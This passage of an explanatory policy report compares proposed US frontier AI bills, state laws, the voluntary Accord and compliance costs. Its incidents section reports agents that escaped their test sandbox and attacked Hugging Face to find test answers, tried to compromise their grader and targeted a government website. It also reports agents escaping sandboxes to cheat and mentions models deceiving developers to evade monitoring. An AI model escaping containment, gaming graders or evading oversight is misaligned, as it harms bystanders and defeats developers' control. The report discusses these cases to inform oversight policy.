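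**Under FRONTIER,** the company needs a current registration and a published safety plan when training begins. If it lacks either, it faces fines, and a court could order it to comply, which might delay the work. Its verifier can examine records and question staff throughout. In June the company itself decides, under its own plan, whether Heron is safe enough for internal use. In September it publishes a transparency report and can release Heron the same day.

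If Heron is much more capable than expected, the verifier may have to withdraw a favorable finding. It must then report within seven days, and the company has a week to answer. The release can go ahead in the meantime unless the Commerce Secretary intervenes.

Now suppose that on September 1 the verifier finds that Heron could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary by September 4. If the Secretary issues a provisional order on September 5, it can last until October 20, and a final order starting on October 20 could last until January 18. Heron could therefore stay off the market for four and a half months before the Secretary needed a new finding. The Secretary could issue the same kind of order on the same grounds during training, during internal use or after the release. If the company later added a major new feature, it would have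 to publish a new transparency report but would not need permission.

**Under MONITOR,** Heron could be released on September 1 only if a verifier had tested it and the government had accepted the result. If that took 60 days from the date Heron was ready, customers would get it on October 31, even if nobody found anything wrong. A refusal would stop the release altogether. The government could also block the model later if it proved dangerous. Hashim and colleagues mention approval only for release, so the company could probably train Heron and use it internally without approval.

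**Under SAFE AI,** the government could step in before training starts. If Heron's training run exceeded a limit CAISI had set on computing power, the company would have to shrink or postpone the run. If the company let older models plan and run experiments by themselves between January and June, CAISI could require people to supervise them. In June, government evaluators would test Heron before the engineers could use it. They would test it again before September 1, and it would have to meet the federal standards. The Secretary could still block the release, and could issue an emergency halting order. After the release, the company would be liable for any unintended harm Heron caused to outsiders.

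If Heron were harmless, the July FRONTIER bill would mean paperwork and outside scrutiny but probably no wait. MONITOR would mean a wait of unknown length, and SAFE AI could mean two rounds of testing and perhaps a smaller model. If Heron were dangerous, all three bills would let the government keep it off the market.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status on December 4, 2026 | House bill, since revised by Trahan | Senate bill | House discussion draft |
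| Who is covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies (July text) | The most advanced models | Frontier models |
| Regulator | New Under Secretary of Commerce (July text) | New Commerce regulator | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary |
| Who checks the model | Company, with a licensed verifier for the largest | Licensed verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
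| Before release | Publish a report | Get government approval | Pass tests against federal standards |
| Limits on pace | None | None | CAISI may set them |
| Halting power | Orders of 45 and 90 days for imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | Government may block dangerous models | Emergency orders for serious and immediate danger |
| Penalties and liability | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying a halting order; no new right to sue (July text) | Unclear | Civil penalties; liability for models' unintended actions |
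| Stronger state laws | Overridden in July text, kept in revision | Kept | Kept |
| Start | Safety plans after one year, verifiers later (July text) | Unclear | Halting orders almost at once, most duties after 18 months |

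## What other federal proposals are there?

Some federal proposals would reduce the industry's regulatory burden by overriding state AI laws. At the other extreme, one bill would ban the kind of system the leading companies say they are trying to build. Several narrower bills fall in between, and most address a single danger, such as an AI agent that nobody can stop.

### What the states already require

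The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Each uses the same computing threshold as the FRONTIER Act, 10²⁶ operations, and puts heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish and follow a safety plan, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines and in whether outsiders must check a company's work, as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* explain.

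| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed it | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

New York's law originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Legislators cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million before the law took effect, bringing them closer to California's limit of $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

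The reporting duty is narrow. Under *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, unless the developer was running a test meant to bring out that behavior. The Hugging Face breach apparently injured nobody, and it began in a test that prompted models to attack software, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it under this law.

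State legislators considered stricter rules. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. None of the newer state bills examined in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, has such a requirement. Outside audits were also dropped from the California and New York bills that became law. CSIS concludes that the most burdensome state proposals failed and that those close to existing industry practice passed.

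### The argument against many different rules

Supporters of overriding these laws argue that having to follow dozens of them hurts companies more than any single law does. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for one light national standard instead of "50 discordant State ones", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law.

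As an example of conflicting rules, CCIA president Matt Schruers said on a December panel that some online safety laws require companies to verify their users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also expected inconsistent rules to burden small businesses most, some of which might withdraw from the more difficult states.

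The group's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws with a single standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Even if the estimate is right, it measures the effect on the government's budget and doesn't show that state laws threaten any AI developer.

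Schruers's argument works better against laws on the use of AI than against the frontier laws. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or a loan, so it could reach many ordinary businesses, as National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains. The three frontier laws cover only a handful of developers, and a company can satisfy all three by following the strictest version of each rule, which mostly means reporting incidents within 72 hours and hiring an auditor. Mondaq advises developers to build a single compliance program for the three states. California and New York allow their regulators to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule.

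Some of the companies seem comfortable with this. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law and said the three states were beginning to create "a de facto national framework". Anthropic also supported the law and sent representatives to the signing, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that the audits would force private firms to make "highly subjective determinations".

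State laws could become more inconsistent, though. Massachusetts and Michigan are considering frontier AI bills, and Michigan's would require outside audits. In November Democrats won full control of six more state governments, Lau and colleagues report. Each existing state law applies to any developer whose models people in that state can use, so one state could impose a much harsher rule on the whole industry. The worry about differing rules is therefore more reasonable as a forecast than as a description of current laws.

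### Federal attempts to override state laws

In 2025 the Republicans' main budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. The vote defeated the simplest form of preemption, in which Congress blocks state laws but sets no rules of its own.

**The executive order.** Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. His December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, pointed out that an order cannot repeal a state law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a theory under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. In late November it was still unclear whether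 either effort would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Pressure may have done more than litigation to weaken or block state AI laws. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill there and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate. The bill's author, Republican Doug Fiefia, has since won a seat in the state Senate and plans to bring the bill back.

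**The White House framework and Blackburn's draft.** The framework that the White House sent Congress on March 20, 2026, called for overriding both existing and future state AI laws. It was a short list of recommendations, and Congress has not passed a bill based on it. In the same week, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a long discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It combined a national standard with a duty of care for AI developers and the repeal of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Blackburn's draft is not among the three bills that Hashim and colleagues considered serious in early December.

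The Great American AI Act, a June draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, offered critics of state AI laws a more limited bargain. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In return, it would have imposed binding federal duties on large frontier developers (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). States would have kept their general laws on matters such as privacy and civil rights, and could still have regulated what happens after a company releases a model.

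Trahan told Hendrix that she would accept preemption only alongside a strong federal standard. Without one, she said, preemption was just a moratorium. The three-year limit was meant to force Congress to revisit the law, which it had never had to do with Section 230. Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft.

The line between development and release would have been hard to draw. California's report, for example, is due when a company releases a model but covers risk tests the company ran beforehand, so a court might have classified that duty as part of either one. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Fiefia, who signed their letter, also objected to the length of the override. "Three years is a lifetime in AI,"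 he said on the December panel. In Congress, Representative Lieu and the other chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

The draft did not advance as a single bill. The July FRONTIER Act kept a narrower override of state law, but Trahan's revision would replace even that with a federal minimum that states could exceed.

### What the critics want instead

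Some opponents of preemption support a national standard. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups sent the Senate a letter asking for one. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent evaluations, with states free to go further. They wrote that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

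Butler suggested that Congress could reduce the patchwork by matching the strongest protections in state law, without a special clause to override the states. States would then have less reason to add their own protections, and the ordinary rule that federal law prevails in a direct conflict would settle the remaining contradictions. This would address much of Schruers's complaint, but only if Congress passes a law as strong as the strictest state's.

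None of the three leading bills would now override a stronger state law, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". This could cause new disputes, because it isn't always easy to judge which law is stronger. A state might require faster incident reports than the federal law but lighter audits, and somebody would have to decide which parts of the state law survive.

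### The narrower bills

**The AI Kill Switch Act** would require companies to keep the technical ability to restrict, slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the rules. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Penalties would run up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from a system, the minimum for coverage, could owe that much after 25 days.

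The bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Like the revenue test, this exclusion might have kept the bill from applying to the Hugging Face breach that prompted it.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also fears that the official standard would create "a sort of false baseline of safety," with companies meeting it and then no longer competing on safety (Reason, *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). His first objection has some force, since a company will usually notice trouble before the government does. But requiring a company to keep a working switch would help the company as well as the government. Thierer's predictions are also much milder than Trump's. He expects the power to be misused and to create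 new problems, and Reason warns of slower innovation in its headline.

The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. If Lieu doesn't get the lame-duck vote he wants, he will be well placed to try again, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus, the fourth-highest post in their leadership.

**The Stop Rogue AI Act** would be easier on developers. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced it on September 9. It would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop guidelines to help organizations find the AI agents on their systems, verify who built them and monitor what they do. The institute's guidelines are normally voluntary, so developers could ignore these without legal penalty unless the bill made them compulsory. The sponsors had not formally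 introduced the bill by mid-September, according to WLRN, and it was not among the leading bills in early December.

**The Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz draft** is broader. In September, Senate majority leader John Thune was negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, which would require them to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. The Commerce Secretary could ask for proof and send government auditors to test products, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

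The negotiators also wanted to let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reports that part of the draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons. The industry would have gained some preemption of state law in exchange for a duty whose cost nobody could yet estimate, because it was unclear what would count as "reasonable".

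Thune thought Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race". His view matters because he leads Trump's party in the Senate. But no agreed text has followed, and in January the Republicans will lose the majority that gives Thune control of the floor and Cruz control of the committee.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

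Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. It has three main parts:

- **A permanent ban.** Nobody could develop or deploy artificial superintelligence.
- **A pause.** Development of advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set safety rules.
- **Licensing.** After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

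The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. A person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", meaning it would have to dissolve, lose its charter and stop doing business for good, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

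The sponsors of the proposed ban on superintelligence have described the term in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, included any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A lawyer could argue that today's best models already meet that test. The September 23 release, carried in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. This narrower definition would leave more room for current products. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, whatever else it can do.

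Either way, the ban would forbid what some companies exist to build. OpenAI's charter says its mission concerns highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is close to the sponsors' definition. Its leaders now write of a time "as we approach superintelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports Casar as saying that the bill also targets AI models that build their own successors.

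The pause would do more immediate damage because it would apply to models well short of superintelligence. The sponsors' summaries do not say exactly what "advanced AI" means, but the pause would surely stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI from training their next frontier models. They could presumably keep selling their current models unless those fell under the ban. The pause could be long. The July FRONTIER bill allows 180 days just to write rules, and its regulator would be part of an existing department. The pause proposal would require Congress to create a department first, and a company could not shorten the pause with an excellent safety record.

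The phrase "out of business" fits this bill because no amount of testing or spending would make superintelligence legal, and the penalty for building it is the end of the company. Investors who have paid for data centers in the hope of much more capable models could also lose a large part of what they expected to earn. The other bills would normally let a company that obeys the rules keep developing and selling better models, though it might have to wait for permission.

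The description fits some companies better than others. Google and Meta make most of their money from advertising and could survive without frontier AI, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend on it. They could still sell existing models and perhaps specialized tools, so obeying the law would not force them to close. But a company with large commitments to pay for computing might well fail during a long pause. Some people in the industry accept that risk. Those who endorsed the bill include a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking for himself.

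Trump cannot have had this bill in mind in his "out of business" interview, because Sanders and Casar announced it nearly four weeks later. His September 14 post came after the announcement, but it was about the milder regulation that industry leaders had requested.

The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. The new Democratic majorities may give Sanders's next version a hearing, but Trump is very unlikely to sign it. The day before the sponsors introduced the original bill, he told the United Nations that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

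## Why do supporters want binding rules instead of voluntary ones?

In the Accord, six companies promised to check their own models and have outsiders check them too. Supporters of a federal law argue that such a promise is not enough, even if the companies are honest. A well-meaning developer may still take too many risks if other people bear most of the damage, or if being cautious would lose it customers. Outsiders cannot correct the developer if they do not know what its models have done. Much of the evidence comes from the summer of 2026.

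### The incidents of 2026

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. About 1,200 AI agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment used for the test, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Roughly 95% of them ran an internal research model. Hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure, apparently expecting to find some of the test's answers there, and agents also tried to compromise the system grading them.

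OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach on July 21. Altman called it "a significant security incident", as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). The company paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and suspended work on its next model, Astra. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check what the agents had done, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the models' behavior. By September OpenAI had isolated its research systems more strictly. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that it had also made Astra pass a test of whether the model respected its developers' intentions before many employees could use it.

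In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) conceded that the breach hurt nobody and had minimal economic cost, but he worried about more capable agents with the same faults. He also wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company, Anthropic.

Anthropic had disclosed cases in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to METR's account in The Decoder. METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that OpenAI's agents also targeted an Australian government website. Dozens of incidents among a vast number of test runs are weak evidence of how likely a serious accident is, but because they occurred at all the major companies, it is hard to blame a single careless one.

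### Damage to other people

Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Economists call a cost that falls on a bystander an externality, and such costs lead even sensible companies to spend too little on safety.

Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $50 million and cut the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. The testing would prevent $100 million of expected damage, twice its cost. But if lawsuits and lost customers would make the developer bear only a fifth of the damage, its own expected saving would be $20 million, leaving it $30 million worse off for having done the testing.

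The seriousness of this problem depends on how much of the harm from an accident falls on the developer. In July, some of it fell on OpenAI, which interrupted its training and delayed a new model. The product-liability claims that Sacks warned the companies about would add to the pressure. That may be enough to deter small accidents with a known culprit.

The threat of a lawsuit works less well for the accidents that the bills address. Amodei feared hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Investors may value a laboratory at over a trillion dollars, but much of that value would vanish immediately if its AI agents disabled the internet. The July FRONTIER bill sets its threshold for catastrophic risk roughly where the threat of a lawsuit starts to become a weaker deterrent.

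### The company that slows down alone

In his essay, Amodei blames commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom". Letting in outside evaluators is the only step in his plan that a company can take alone, and Anthropic has begun to do it. The plan's limits on the pace of AI development depend on other companies and governments.

Amodei does not think that competition always makes companies less careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is an argument for voluntary action from one of the best-known supporters of a law. It should work best for practices that are cheap and easy to see, such as publishing a risk report. But a company that holds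 back its best model for three months loses sales every day, and attracting a few more job candidates is unlikely to make up for that.

American antitrust law is an obstacle to a voluntary agreement among AI companies to slow down together. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such a pact as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act may forbid. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. OpenAI says it will work with other laboratories on shared safety standards, with or without the government's support. Shared standards for monitoring probably carry less legal risk than an agreement to slow development.

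The antitrust problem alone justifies only a narrow law that lets willing companies make a pact and forces nobody to join. Amodei prefers regulation because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes that passage and argues that the result would be a cartel that protects Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has a similar suspicion but agrees with Amodei that an unrestrained race is a recipe for the worst outcomes. He points out that Anthropic is winning that race, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. This distrust of Anthropic is a better argument against a private pact than against a statute, because Congress has to debate a statute in public and courts can review how officials apply it.

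### What only the developers know

Customers can judge whether a model writes good software, but they can't know what it did in the developer's own tests or how well the developer was watching. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports that nearly all the recent cases of misbehaving agents came to light after the fact. California's reporting law probably would not have required OpenAI to tell the state about the July breach. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a late September New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. An outside evaluator with the right to question staff might have heard those warnings much earlier.

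OpenAI had itself described the problem seven weeks before it disclosed the breach. In OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published on June 2, the company wrote that policymakers had "limited visibility" into recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI speeds up the building of its successors. It concluded that the world needed "more than voluntary commitments". Its proposals included:

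- yearly outside audits of large developers, and protection for employees who report dangers;
- incident reports, and penalties for companies that break the rules;
- a compulsory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release.

CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. The blueprint is stricter before a release than the July FRONTIER bill, which requires no government test, but it is much milder than the MONITOR Act. OpenAI also wanted the federal law to override state laws on the same risks, so it had something to gain from a bargain with Congress.

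The July breach exposed a gap in the blueprint, which would have required companies to report incidents "involving deployed models". Most of the agents in the breach ran a model that OpenAI had not deployed. In September Lehane wrote that companies should have to notify the victim promptly if a model gets past another organization's security during development or testing and gains access to its protected systems or data. He also admitted that the laboratories "largely set their own rules" for frontier risks, and he urged Congress to act before it adjourned.

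To address hidden information, Amodei would give evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. His November essay also proposes risk assessments, tests and audits, and limits on the speed of development that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. Of the three leading bills, the SAFE AI draft comes closest to these proposals.

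Officials who know little about a model may write rules that forbid the wrong thing or miss the real danger. That is a reason to begin with reporting and inspection, and to add stricter powers once the government knows more.

### The June order and the Accord

A company can decline a voluntary review, though officials have informal ways to press it to take part. Opponents of a new statute can still point to a growing set of voluntary measures. The White House issued an executive order on advanced AI the day before OpenAI's blueprint appeared, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The order created a voluntary 30-day review of frontier models. OpenAI welcomed the order as an important step forward but still asked for a law.

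The Accord of September 29 goes further. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its text, which sets out four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
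3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that faults are put right.

The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so in this respect the Accord is well designed.

The companies' voluntary commitments initially had no deadlines. On December 3, the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They agreed to set up an internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for their controls by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They must also have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The White House said only that the companies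 "will aim to" have their board committees meet by that date (CNA, 2026).

One clear advantage of the voluntary approach is that it would start sooner. The companies should have auditors three months after signing the Accord, while the main duties in the July FRONTIER bill would probably not begin before 2028. If the danger is as near as Amodei thinks, a weak check this winter may be worth more than a strong one in 2028. Nothing in the Accord prevents Congress from also passing a law, and the Accord itself allows that it "may make sense to codify" the steps later.

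Sanger notes that President Biden reached an agreement similar to the Accord with many of the same companies in July 2023. Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped write it, told Sanger that the people who drafted it knew pledges alone would not be enough, so Biden followed them with an executive order. Trump then overrode the order. Buchanan is not neutral, since he has consulted for Anthropic and other companies, but the sequence of events is undisputed. A later president could drop the Accord just as easily, but could not repeal a statute without Congress.

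The next table compares the Accord with the July FRONTIER bill, the most detailed of the leading proposals, as the bill would apply to the largest developers.

| | The Accord | July FRONTIER bill |
|---|---|---|
| Safety controls | Company's own minimum standards | Company's own published plan, which it must follow |
| Outside checks | Auditor hired by December 31, with no date for finishing | Yearly audit, and a verifier's report at least every six months |
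| Who gets the outside findings | A committee of the company's board | The company and, for verifiers' reports, the government |
| Public report on each new model | None | Required |
| Incident reports to the government | None | Within 72 hours |
| Power to block a model | None | Orders of 45 and 90 days |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

The top two rows are much alike. Companies that keep the Accord will already be paying for a good part of what the bill would require, so the law would add less cost than its list of duties suggests. The differences are in who finds out about a failure and who can act on it.

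### If a company breaks its word

Suppose an auditor finds in April that a signatory's monitoring would have missed a breach like the one in July. Under the Accord, the finding goes to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the fault. A determined committee could force the chief executive to act, but if the committee did nothing, the government, the public and the next potential victim might never hear of the finding. Under the July bill, the Under Secretary would learn of a verifier's finding as soon as the company did.

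Different companies' audits may also be hard to compare. The Accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories are to meet regularly to work out standards. Until they agree on them, one company's auditor may test the controls by attacking them while another's only reads the paperwork, and both may report no problems.

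Voluntary evaluation is also weak because developers pay their own evaluators. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm with a contract of that size has reason to keep its client happy. The July bill has the same flaw, though a careless verifier could lose its license.

The Accord carries no legal weight, Eastland reports, and Trump called it "morally binding". A signatory that ignored it would break no law, though it would get bad publicity and annoy a White House that can make its life difficult. Companies that never signed have made no promise at all. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

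Other laws may give the promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that advertised an audit it had never commissioned. California law is firmer, since it would require a large developer that wrote the Accord's controls into its published safety plan to follow them. That obligation, though, would come from a binding rule.

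### Are prosecutors and courts enough?

Trump's other answer is that the Department of Justice is the guardrail. This is a good answer to deliberate misuse, because a person who uses a model to hack a bank and steal money or to make a biological weapon is already committing a serious crime, and an AI statute would add little to the threat of prison.

Criminal law deals poorly with accidents. The main federal hacking law punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally. OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, so a prosecutor would struggle to find a person with the necessary intent. Prosecutors also usually act after the harm is done, and they do not review a company's test results to see whether its next model is safe to switch on.

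Civil courts fill part of the gap. A business that an AI agent has damaged can sue the developer for negligence, without any new agency or license. Existing law also costs a careful developer almost nothing, which is less than any system of audits would cost. But the business has to discover whose agent did the damage and then prove that the developer was careless, and most of the evidence is on the developer's computers. Reporting duties and the SAFE AI draft's liability rule would both make existing law work better.

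### Is it too early to legislate?

The more persuasive objection to a statute is that it could come too early. OpenAI admits in its blueprint that nobody can reliably measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, and a law that names today's tests could oblige companies to keep running them after researchers have found better ones. OpenAI also advised Congress to give CAISI staff, money and expertise before giving it large new duties. Even Amodei thinks timing matters, and writes that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of that time.

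These points are strongest against licensing and capability limits, since an agency with poor tests would approve dangerous models and delay safe ones. They are much weaker objections to requiring companies to report a break-in or send an audit to the government. Officials don't need new science to receive a report, and California already requires some. The July FRONTIER bill also largely avoids the problem of outdated tests because it leaves most technical methods to verifiers.

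Waiting has its own risks, because a statute takes effect slowly. If Congress waits for an accident serious enough to settle the argument, the rules won't take effect until a year or two afterward.

### What voters think

Voters seem to favor stricter rules. In a Quinnipiac University poll that Eastland cited on September 30, more than seven in ten said they preferred candidates who back stricter AI guardrails. The result fits the November exit poll, in which a majority called AI and data centers important to their vote.

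Neither poll shows that the public prefers a statute to the Accord. A voter who wants stricter guardrails might be satisfied with tougher voluntary audits, or might want Sanders's ban. The word "guardrails", if the pollsters used it, makes it easy to agree, and fewer people would probably agree if the question mentioned slower medical research or a Chinese lead. The exit poll asked about AI and data centers together, so some of that majority may have been thinking of their electricity bills.

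## What would the rules cost a large AI developer?

The largest developers could easily afford the reports, tests and audits in the three leading bills. Delays, lawsuits and limits on capability growth could cost them far more, but how much depends on decisions regulators and courts haven't made yet. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what any of the 2026 bills would cost a developer. The best guides are estimates for similar rules, the prices of recent audits and the companies' own accounts.

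| Cost | Which bill would create it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and paperwork | All three | Mostly fixed, whatever the company's size |
| Tests and audits | All three, with private verifiers in FRONTIER and MONITOR and government evaluators in SAFE AI | How many models the company builds and how deeply outsiders look |
| Delayed release | MONITOR for every advanced model, SAFE AI if testing runs long, FRONTIER only after a halting order | The length of the wait and the model's expected sales |
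| Liability and insurance | SAFE AI | The damage that the company's models do to others |
| Limits on capability growth | SAFE AI | How tight the limits are, and how much growth the company needs to pay its bills |

### Staff and paperwork

The closest official estimate is for a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. Developers of advanced models would have had to report to the department every quarter and answer its follow-up questions within 30 days. According to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), the department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. If all 15 had to report, they would have averaged about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's time.

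Three trade groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, said the estimate was much too low. The head of a payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each developer. Rinehart also distrusts official estimates because federal auditors have found large errors in them. He asked three AI chatbots to make their own estimates, which ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year. A chatbot's guess is weak evidence, but the dispute matters little for a large company, because even 1,140 hours at $400 an hour would cost $456,000.

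The July FRONTIER bill requires much more than quarterly answers, so a large developer would need a permanent team to write its safety plan, reports and risk summaries. The budget of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on standards for AI audits, suggests what such staff would cost. AVERI wants $13 million for 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026). That comes to about $460,000 per person per year, including overhead. At that rate, a compliance team of 50 would cost $23 million a year.

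State governments have published little about what frontier AI rules would cost developers. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) estimated the state's own costs under its frontier law but gave no figure for developers. California's Justice Department expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mainly on eight staff. The analysis also describes an earlier draft of the bill. According to the California Assembly, legislators later dropped the yearly audits and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. There seems to be no official estimate of developers' costs under New York's law either.

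### The European estimate

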